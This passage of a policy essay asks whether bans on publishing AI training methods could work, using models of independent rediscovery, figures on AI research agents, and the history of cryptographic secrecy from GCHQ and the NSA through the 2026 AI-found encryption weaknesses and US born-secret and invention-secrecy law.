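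Merton also argued that many discoveries appear to have only one discoverer because publication stopped the others. Scientists who were close to the same result read about it and moved on. Under a publication ban, researchers would not know that someone had already found a method, so more of them would continue and find it themselves.

Machine learning researchers have also discovered the same method independently. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted a method for training models that generate images, now called the variational autoencoder. Three DeepMind researchers posted essentially the same method less than a month later. Secret work gets duplicated too. British government cryptographers invented public-key cryptography several years before academics published it. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had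 separately found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet.

### How long until someone else finds it

A simple model shows how the wait for an independent discovery depends on the number of people looking. Suppose that *N* groups outside the company are working on the problem, and each has a chance *p* of finding the method in any given year. Together they make about *Np* discoveries a year, so the expected wait for the first one is about

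1/(*Np*) years

If each group has a 1% chance per year of finding the method, the average wait is half a year with 200 groups and five years with 20. The actual wait could be much shorter or longer. The probability that nobody has found the method after *t* years is about e^(−*Npt*). With 200 groups, that is 14% after one year. With 20 groups, it is 82% after one year and 37% after five.

The formula gives the wait until the first group finds the method, but a publication ban can keep the method from most groups for much longer. Any one group, with a 1% chance each year, would take 100 years on average to find it. If the first finder can publish, all 200 groups have the method after about half a year. If a ban keeps each finder quiet, the others have to keep searching, and only about ten groups would know the method after five years. If each of those ten had a 10% chance of leaking it in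 a year, there would be a 65% chance of at least one leak in the next year.

Nobody has measured *p* for machine learning methods, and it certainly differs from group to group. Suppose instead that ten of the 200 groups have a 10% chance each and the other 190 have a 0.1% chance. The expected wait is then about ten months. Without those ten groups, the wait would be more than five years, even though 95% of the groups would still be working. Stopping those ten would therefore lengthen the wait far more than stopping a hundred of the others.

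Some methods are also easier to rediscover than others. If half of all secret methods have a *p* of 2% and half have a *p* of 0.1%, 20 groups would take an average of two and a half years to find an easy one and 50 years to find a hard one. A government that looked only at the methods still secret after ten years would conclude that secrecy worked very well, because its sample would exclude most of the easy methods, which other groups would already have found.

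The model also assumes that the groups' chances are independent and do not change over time. In practice, the groups read the same papers and share habits, so all 200 may overlook an idea for years. A new chip or a better open-weight model can then make the idea obvious to many of them at once. News can also raise *p*, as when OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning had improved o1 and every competitor became more likely to find a similar method. A ban would lower *p* by hiding partial results that groups could otherwise build on.

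Finally, the formula can overstate how much extra groups speed up discovery, because it implies that ten times as many groups will always find a method ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes forecasts that ignore limits on how much research can be done in parallel. If the decisive experiment takes three months, adding more groups cannot shorten the wait to a week.

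### Models that have already read the papers

Before AI systems could help, a person who wanted to use a published method had to understand it or find someone who did. A graduate student can now download an open-weight model that will explain attention, write a working version of GRPO and help her debug her code. The model learned to do this from papers, textbooks and programs in its training data. Removing the papers from arXiv would not change the copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and the company that released it cannot recall them.

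Such models might also supply some of the tacit knowledge whose absence slows down people working from a paper. Edward Raff had far more success reproducing papers whose authors answered his questions, and a model can answer many such questions about a well-known method. It would help much less with a method that was still unpublished when the model was trained, although a user could give it a leaked paper.

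Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can automate restricted research, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. These limits would not affect models that people had already downloaded. Scher also warns that nobody can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a model that scored below the maximum might still be able to do the research after further training.

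### Agents that do research

AI companies increasingly use AI agents, models that can run programs and work on a task for hours, to do their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. To estimate how often agents succeeded, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine tasks whose outcome it could determine. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half had required someone to step in at least once.

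OpenAI followed this in November with estimates that counted only tasks finished without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

| Work that OpenAI gave to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
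| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Its interviews suggest that new ideas still came mostly from people, but that this was changing. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the people interviewed credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

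Figures from other companies support the same conclusion. The Rundown AI also reported Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although it had no controlled experiment.

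### TasteVal

A team trying to rediscover a method has to choose which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts. They created eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and training small language models. In each attempt, a person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI model wrote and ran the code for everyone, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

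Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert could use a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation, spread over at most 120 hours. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard. Twenty models then tried the tasks, usually six times each. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model received a multiplier of 2.

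The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration was only in how quickly models reached good results.

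An unmonitored group could run experiments of this size under MIRI's proposed agreement. One H100 is far below the limit of 16. At full speed, it would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in 40 hours, about one-seventieth of the 10²² at which a training run would need approval. The group would still need access to an AI model that is good at research. Anthropic could block this use of Opus 5.5 because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, and the best open-weight models are some months behind.

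The tasks were easier than much real research. Each had a clear score that took only minutes to compute, and every researcher knew which problem to solve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Models also seem to be worse than people at choosing a problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. A published list of banned topics could help models choose which problems to work on.

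Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Most models adjusted known recipes or combined known parts, a few changed a part, and none invented a new one. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a theory by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that fits this result. They compare research agents to robots that pick every apple up to a certain height and cannot reach the rest. If they are right, agents will quickly find the easier secrets but not the harder ones.

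That limit protects a publication ban less than it seems to. None of the human experts invented a new part either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. Many valuable methods were developed in these ways, including the *DAPO* team's changes to GRPO and Moonshot's changes to Muon. An agent can find such changes without being original if it can run enough experiments and recognize which changes helped.

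### Watching people when machines do the work

A ban enforced by watching people works only if research needs many of them. Experts have employers, salaries and colleagues who might report them, and only a few thousand have worked on frontier models. Scher points out that most AI research now requires both experts and chips, but will require only chips once AI systems are good enough at it. An AI system that does research can be copied in minutes, and a small model can run on home hardware.

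OpenAI's figures give a rough sense of how much smaller a secret team could become. In October, its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. At that rate, 30 people would have about 170 workdays of agent activity a day, or about one for each of the 168 people Moonshot credited with Kimi K2. Agents waste a lot of that time, and OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment, so 30 people could not yet replace 168. But a team of 30 would have far fewer people who might talk to an inspector, and an official tracking conference attendees might not know any of them.

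Automation also changes the waiting-time model, because a thousand copies of one AI system can't be counted as a thousand independent groups. They have learned from the same data, so they will tend to find and miss the same ideas. If a company's model discovers a better optimizer, anyone with a copy of that model can probably get it to make the same discovery by giving it the same problem and enough computation. Releasing the model could therefore give the method away even if the company published nothing, locked up its notes and kept its employees silent.

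Scher expects intensive monitoring of AI systems to raise fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. An inspector could read everything an agent wrote on a registered cluster, while few countries would allow the same monitoring of a human scientist's conversations. But this would not cover an agent running on a few unregistered chips.

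## Cryptography, where governments have tried this before

Governments have tried before to restrict mathematical methods that civilians could develop on ordinary equipment. Those methods belonged to cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes that keep messages private. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American communications, and until the 1970s it had little competition from universities. When academics began to publish important work in the field, the US government spent more than twenty years trying to slow its spread. In 2026 the NSA tried again, this time with AI companies.

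A method in cryptography can be as short as the formula for attention, so a mathematician can memorize it and take it elsewhere. The comparison with machine learning is weakest on hardware. One person can test a new cipher on a single computer, and the finished cipher runs on a phone, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. A government that failed to keep a training method secret might still stop people from using it at scale, which was never possible with ciphers. A ban is therefore harder to enforce in cryptography than in frontier training, but the comparison is fair for machine learning methods that work on a few chips.

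### The secret British discovery

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to have to share a key beforehand, and armed forces struggled to distribute enough keys. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled asking himself in bed one night whether a recipient could read a coded message without an earlier exchange of keys. He proved within minutes that this was possible in theory and described the proof in a secret report in January 1970.

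Cryptographers now call Ellis's idea public-key cryptography. The recipient has two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the recipient has the private key that unlocks it. Ellis admitted that his number theory was too weak to make the idea practical. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, did so in November 1973. In his method the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. The sender turns a message, written as a number M, into

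C = Mᴺ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The recipient can recover M because she knows P and Q. An eavesdropper knows only N, and an ordinary computer has no practical way to split a 600-digit N into its prime factors.

Their colleague Malcolm Williamson later found a simple way for two people to agree on a key in public. Both know a base x and a modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ mod q, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ mod q. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and both get xᵃᵇ mod q. If x is 3, q is 17 and the secret numbers are 6 and 7, they send 15 and 11, and both get 8. An eavesdropper could solve this example by trying every possibility, but couldn't do so if q had hundreds of digits.

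Academics soon found the same methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and then the same key exchange Williamson had found. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA, a slightly more general version of Cocks's method.

| Method | Secret report | First public version | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
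| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure understates Williamson's lead, because Ellis writes that Williamson thought of the method long before writing it down. Secrecy met the standard of suppression for a few years, until others rediscovered the method independently. The NSA later accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen classified work. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had also come up with a slower version of the idea in 1974.

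GCHQ did not reveal its own discovery of public-key cryptography until 1997, two decades after the secret had lost its value. It first released retyped copies of the reports, and some historians complained that nobody could check them against the originals. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim anyway.

The secrecy also kept the method from people the agency would have wanted to have it. Campbell quotes Williamson admitting in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have asked anyone in the world. An American designer of equipment for verifying arms control treaties first learned of digital signatures, another use of public-key cryptography, from *Scientific American*. He started work at once, and by 1986 American monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear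 test site used RSA. A laboratory hiding a machine learning method would have less trouble recognizing its value, because it can train a model and measure its performance, while Williamson had no experiment that could show his method was secure.

### A secret that lasted sixteen years

IBM kept a different cryptographic method secret for much longer. In 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, its researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If some differences between the results appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. IBM designed the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack and, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain the design.

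Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently discovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), confirmed in 1994 that IBM had discovered the attack earlier. The substitution tables in DES were public for most of the time between the two discoveries, but outsiders didn't know the reasoning behind them, much as users of an open-weight model may not know which optimizer its developers used.

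This is probably the best historical evidence that suppression can work for a short mathematical method. But very few people outside governments and IBM studied ciphers in the 1970s, whereas machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers who might independently discover a suppressed method.

### The letter and the secrecy orders

The NSA had no such arrangement with universities. In July 1977 an engineer named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about a symposium planned for October at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography might break weapons export laws, which also covered codes. He gave only his home address, but *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) identifies him as an NSA employee. The agency said he had acted on his own.

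Hellman took the threat seriously. SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* quotes his recollection that the penalty was about five years in jail. Stanford's lawyer believed that applying the export law to research was unconstitutional, but told him that only a court could settle the matter. The talks on the Stanford work went ahead at the symposium on October 10, according to Stanford CIS. Hellman gave them himself because a tenured professor was better placed than his students to survive a long prosecution.

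The letter delayed MIT's distribution of the RSA paper by a few months. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August and told readers they could get the full paper by sending a stamped envelope. Thousands wrote in. The MIT researchers stopped sending copies while lawyers considered the risk, then mailed them in December. The delay affected only the details, since the magazine had already explained the main idea.

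In 1978 the government went beyond warnings and ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, not to disclose a device he had invented for encrypting data. He had applied for a patent on it about six months earlier, in October 1977. His university objected publicly. Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978) reported on June 22 that the government had lifted the order the week before, so it lasted about two months.

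A second order covered the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens band radio that Carl Nicolai and three partners had invented. Time put its cost at about $100, far below that of similar devices. The NSA's technical staff opposed the order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought that the device relied on well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door", according to an internal history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Bobby Inman, the agency's director, overruled them, choosing to "err on the side of national security", according to Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The government withdrew this order too, after about six months.

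Each order delayed one invention by months and drew far more attention to it than a patent usually gets. The disagreement inside the NSA is a bad sign for anyone who would have to classify machine learning methods. The agency employed some of the world's best cryptographers, and they could not agree on whether a device that had already been built was dangerous.

### Voluntary review

Inman first sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act that would restrict cryptographic research. His bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). He then turned to negotiation. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group with NSA support, and in February 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review. Authors would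 send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes, but they would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The NSA appears to have reviewed at most a few hundred papers during the 1980s and asked for changes in only a handful, though reliable counts are hard to find. A typical author faced a short wait, and anyone who disliked the scheme could ignore it. The scheme therefore fell far short of suppression, but it gave the NSA an early look at work by people who cooperated.

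The government also had some influence through research funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his proposed research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would then control what he could publish. After a public dispute, the foundation agreed to fund the work itself. Funding might have given the NSA more control than a review that authors could decline, but only over researchers who accepted the money.

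One reader was enough to defeat a voluntary agreement not to publish in 1989. Ralph Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper describing new ciphers. The NSA objected to its publication, and Xerox, which sold a great deal to the government, agreed to hold it back. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle and Xerox had both complied, but they could not recall the copies already sent to reviewers. Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year.

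By then official opinion had partly turned against secrecy. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1982 review by the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that "security through secrecy" would inhibit science and weaken American technology enough to harm security.

### PGP and the export rules

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email with RSA. A friend put it on the internet, and people abroad had copies almost immediately. US customs officials began investigating in 1993 whether this amounted to exporting a weapon without a license. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone.

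The investigation kept Zimmermann in legal trouble for three years but barely slowed PGP's spread. In 1995 MIT Press printed its complete source code as a book, because the government treated printed books differently from software. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages of a newer edition and rebuilt the program from them. The code was thousands of lines long, so even a method that needs a lot of code could get past a rule that treated paper and disks differently.

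The same export rules were much more effective against large companies. From 1992 the government readily approved software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, or binary digits. A 40-bit key has

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape web browser in about eight days, trying the possible keys on some 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values. Anyone could read how to build strong encryption, and Europeans could download PGP, but for most of the 1990s an ordinary foreign user of an American browser got the weak version.

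The export rules achieved partial exclusion, keeping strong encryption out of a mainstream foreign market for about eight years, long after the methods had become public. They worked because Netscape, Microsoft and IBM had products to sell and executives who could go to prison. Companies with foreign customers sometimes shipped the weak version at home too, to avoid maintaining two versions. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

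The same companies eventually helped end the policy. They complained that foreign rivals were taking their customers, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Online shopping also needed strong encryption, and some courts had treated source code as protected speech. The government moved most commercial encryption off the weapons list in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a review.

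AI companies would have similar reasons to oppose a ban on methods that cut their computing bills. An agreement that included both the United States and China would weaken the complaint about foreign rivals, which was very effective in the 1990s. But domestic demand for cheaper AI would remain, and a government under pressure from large employers might narrow the ban long before a banned method leaked.

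### The discoveries of 2026

The new dispute concerns ways to break encryption, and AI systems now do much of the searching for them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

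The government had issued its own warning three days earlier, urging organizations to adopt the post-quantum standards immediately, and eight large technology companies backed the advice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Financial markets still reacted badly, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the companies' statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of confusing messages.

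The government and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computation. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

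On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptographic research. According to Geo News' version of the report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the possible rules would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA would see significant findings first. Companies would also have to limit how customers can use AI models to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

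These measures resemble what Inman wanted in the late 1970s. The first look is prepublication review that the author can't refuse, and the clearance rule would restrict the research itself. The limit on customers has no equivalent in that period, because nobody could rent a machine that did cryptographic research.

### Who paused, and when

The reports agree that the NSA asked for a pause but differ on who complied and when. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) and *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) both summarized the Reuters story but gave different dates. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed earlier accounts from the New York Times and the technology publication The Information.

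| Account | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geo News, carrying Reuters | Paused since October | Paused, no month given | Near standstill since November |
| Oreskovic | Paused, no month given | Paused since October | Paused since November |
| Wheatley | Paused in October | Paused in November | Paused in November |
| Faisal | Asked to pause "in recent weeks" | Asked to pause; staff told to stop some work in mid-November | Not mentioned |
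| VandeHei | Asked to pause | Asked to pause | Asked to pause |

VandeHei adds that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Oreskovic probably attached Anthropic's date to OpenAI by mistake. Wheatley also writes that the order to stop came only in the week of the public warning, which does not fit his own dates. Anthropic most likely stopped in October and the other two in November, but none of the three has confirmed this.

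The scope of the pause is also uncertain. The New York Times described a request to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA, which is less than a complete halt. Anthropic also published four papers on November 30 about the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, so the pause apparently did not stop it from releasing some finished research.

Despite these doubts, the government seems to have achieved partial exclusion within weeks and without a new law. It needed cooperation from three companies that each had a lot to lose, whereas in the 1970s it faced professors and inventors who wanted to publish. The strongest cryptographic research now depends on unreleased models running on company computers. That makes the episode a closer precedent for frontier AI than PGP, at least until anyone can download equally capable models.

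### Can the findings stay secret?

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier expects other researchers to reproduce the results soon with unrestricted AI systems, and thinks some may already have done so. He wants the companies to disclose what they found so that independent experts can study it. The Wall Street Journal reported his views, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed them in *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026). The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

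The discovery supports them, because two companies found weaknesses separately before either had published. The companies do not say in their statement that they found the same weakness, but the statement suggests that a well-equipped group has a high chance of finding something. A Reuters source mentioned some estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic already had its result when it paused in October, a Chinese company could have an equally capable model by January 2027, though it would still have to choose the right problem and pay for the computation.

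Public warnings make that choice easier. Cryptographers quickly guessed that the weakness involved P-256, a widely used form of elliptic curve cryptography, which is based on arithmetic with points on a curve. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points to the NSA's advice on what to use until the switch to post-quantum encryption is complete. The advice still allowed larger curves and some versions of RSA, which implied that 256-bit curves were the problem. Wang also speculates that the NSA had known of the weakness for years, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. Either way, the agency could hardly have told people which systems to stop using without hinting at which ones an attacker should examine. A published list of forbidden machine learning methods would have the same drawback.

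Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, accepts that others may be able to reproduce the findings with existing AI. He argued in the same Wall Street Journal report that temporary secrecy is still useful because it gives defenders time and reduces the harm. Sullivan is defending a delay, so Soghoian's point about monopolies does not refute his argument. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, and the most important systems earlier. If a rival finds the attack in January, every system that has already switched will be safe from it. Secrecy can therefore help even if it ends before the whole internet has switched, although messages recorded before the switch could remain exposed.

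A ban on publishing training methods would not have this advantage, because a better optimizer stays useful for as long as people train models. Keeping a method secret for six months would be worthwhile only if governments or researchers used the time for something else, such as making AI systems safer or installing controls on chips.

Even a temporary pause has drawbacks. Reuters's sources say AI researchers and cryptographers are frustrated that leading American companies have almost stopped this work just when defenders most need to know which ciphers are weak. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian also distrusts the NSA's motives, since an agency that breaks codes may prefer to keep a weakness for its own use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam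 Altman, sided with the government, saying it was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

By December 7 neither the NSA nor the companies had published any rules. A clearance requirement would be hardest on the companies' foreign employees, and the government could classify some cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. Under the 1981 scheme they could have declined to take part.

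## Legal powers to forbid publication

In 2026 the NSA could persuade AI companies to pause their cryptographic research, but no American law would let it stop a graduate student from posting a new optimizer. The government has legal powers over nuclear weapons data, patent applications and exports, and Congress could try to extend any of them to machine learning. Courts would then have to decide whether the extension violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

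### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, comes closest to a publication ban on a whole subject. It controls "Restricted Data", meaning all data about making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special material they need, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data is secret without an official having to classify it, so a physicist who designs a bomb in her own notebook has created a government secret. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, government lawyers called this idea "classified at birth" and explained that Congress wanted officials to be able to assess sensitive information before anyone could spread it.

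A born-secret rule would apply from the moment of discovery. This would suit machine learning, because a student can post a new optimizer in minutes, and the post would be illegal even if no official had heard of the method. But researchers would have to recognize that the rule covered their work. A physicist generally knows when she is designing a bomb, but a chemist who builds a faster drug-discovery model might not know that she has found a restricted method.

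The Department of Energy has softened the rule for private citizens. Its regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presume that new information is secret if it fits the definition, until the director of classification rules on it. But only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify information that someone produced privately, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. According to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, the department adopted this procedure in 1998 after public interest groups criticized the idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

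The first notice under the procedure was the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). An Australian company had developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, and the technology's owners did not contest the decision. Secrecy News at first called the case unique, then printed a correction after an official recalled at least one other, involving a similar laser technology. Two senior officials can personally decide a case every few years but could not review every new machine learning paper, so Congress would have to let junior officials decide or leave researchers to judge for themselves.

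### *United States v. The Progressive*

The main test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland was a freelance writer and anti-nuclear activist with an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. Morland (2005) later said he had wanted to promote disarmament by showing people what was inside a hydrogen bomb, and had also hoped to challenge the Atomic Energy Act in court.

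In January 1978 Morland asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew how the bomb worked, and a student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government made bomb parts, gave him a partly correct answer. He compared incomplete drawings from two encyclopedias. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, gave him $500 for travel, and he took the public tours of six of the seven factories that made the components. He also showed drawings to scientists and listened to their objections. That November a veteran of the wartime bomb project looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and told him what was missing. Morland then saw how the two drawings fit together, and by December he had a diagram for the magazine.

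His editors sent the draft to outside readers. It reached George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had for years challenged his students to work out the secret, and he passed it to the Department of Energy. The editors also asked the department to check the facts in a final version. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8, 1979.

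Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day and a preliminary injunction on March 26, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He rejected the argument that Morland had only collected public facts, since it took expertise to tell which facts were relevant. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a mistaken injunction, whereas mistakenly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

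Much of this reasoning would help a government defend a ban on publishing machine learning methods. Warren treated delay as a sufficient reason to stop publication, even if other countries would eventually build the bomb anyway. He also saw that selecting the right facts can be as valuable as discovering them. This applies to machine learning, where there are thousands of short ideas and few of them work.

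The injunction soon became difficult to defend. Government scientists complained that officials, by fighting the article, had confirmed that Morland's design was roughly right. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf at the Los Alamos library, but Warren kept the injunction in place because the government had declassified the report by mistake. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped its cases.

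*The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue and his corrections a month later. Morland recalled that several of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong. He learned the correct ideas from an anonymous envelope, documents that came to light during the case, and the court's files. A press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, quotes the government's lawyers as admitting that some of their sealed filings were more sensitive than the article. The injunction delayed one article by about six months and brought it far more readers than the magazine's usual 40,000.

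No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so a government that copied the born-secret rule for machine learning could cite only a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts need not follow. Notes to the website version of *Article VIII* suggest that the case might have let the Supreme Court decide whether the rule is constitutional.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, by contrast, nothing is secret until an official issues an order, and officials usually learn of an invention from a patent application. Patent office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and show the relevant ones to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have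 it renewed indefinitely, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Anyone who knows about an order and deliberately breaks it faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalty* provision.

The government uses this power often, but rarely against private citizens. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the patent office's figures for each fiscal year, which ends in September.

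| Secrecy orders | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force at the end of the year | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
| New | 45 | 61 | 87 | 125 | 356 |
| New, on private inventors | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives newer figures for fiscal 2025, with 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 on private inventors. Over the five years in the table, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders. The rest went to inventors working for the government or under government contracts, most of whom could expect some secrecy.

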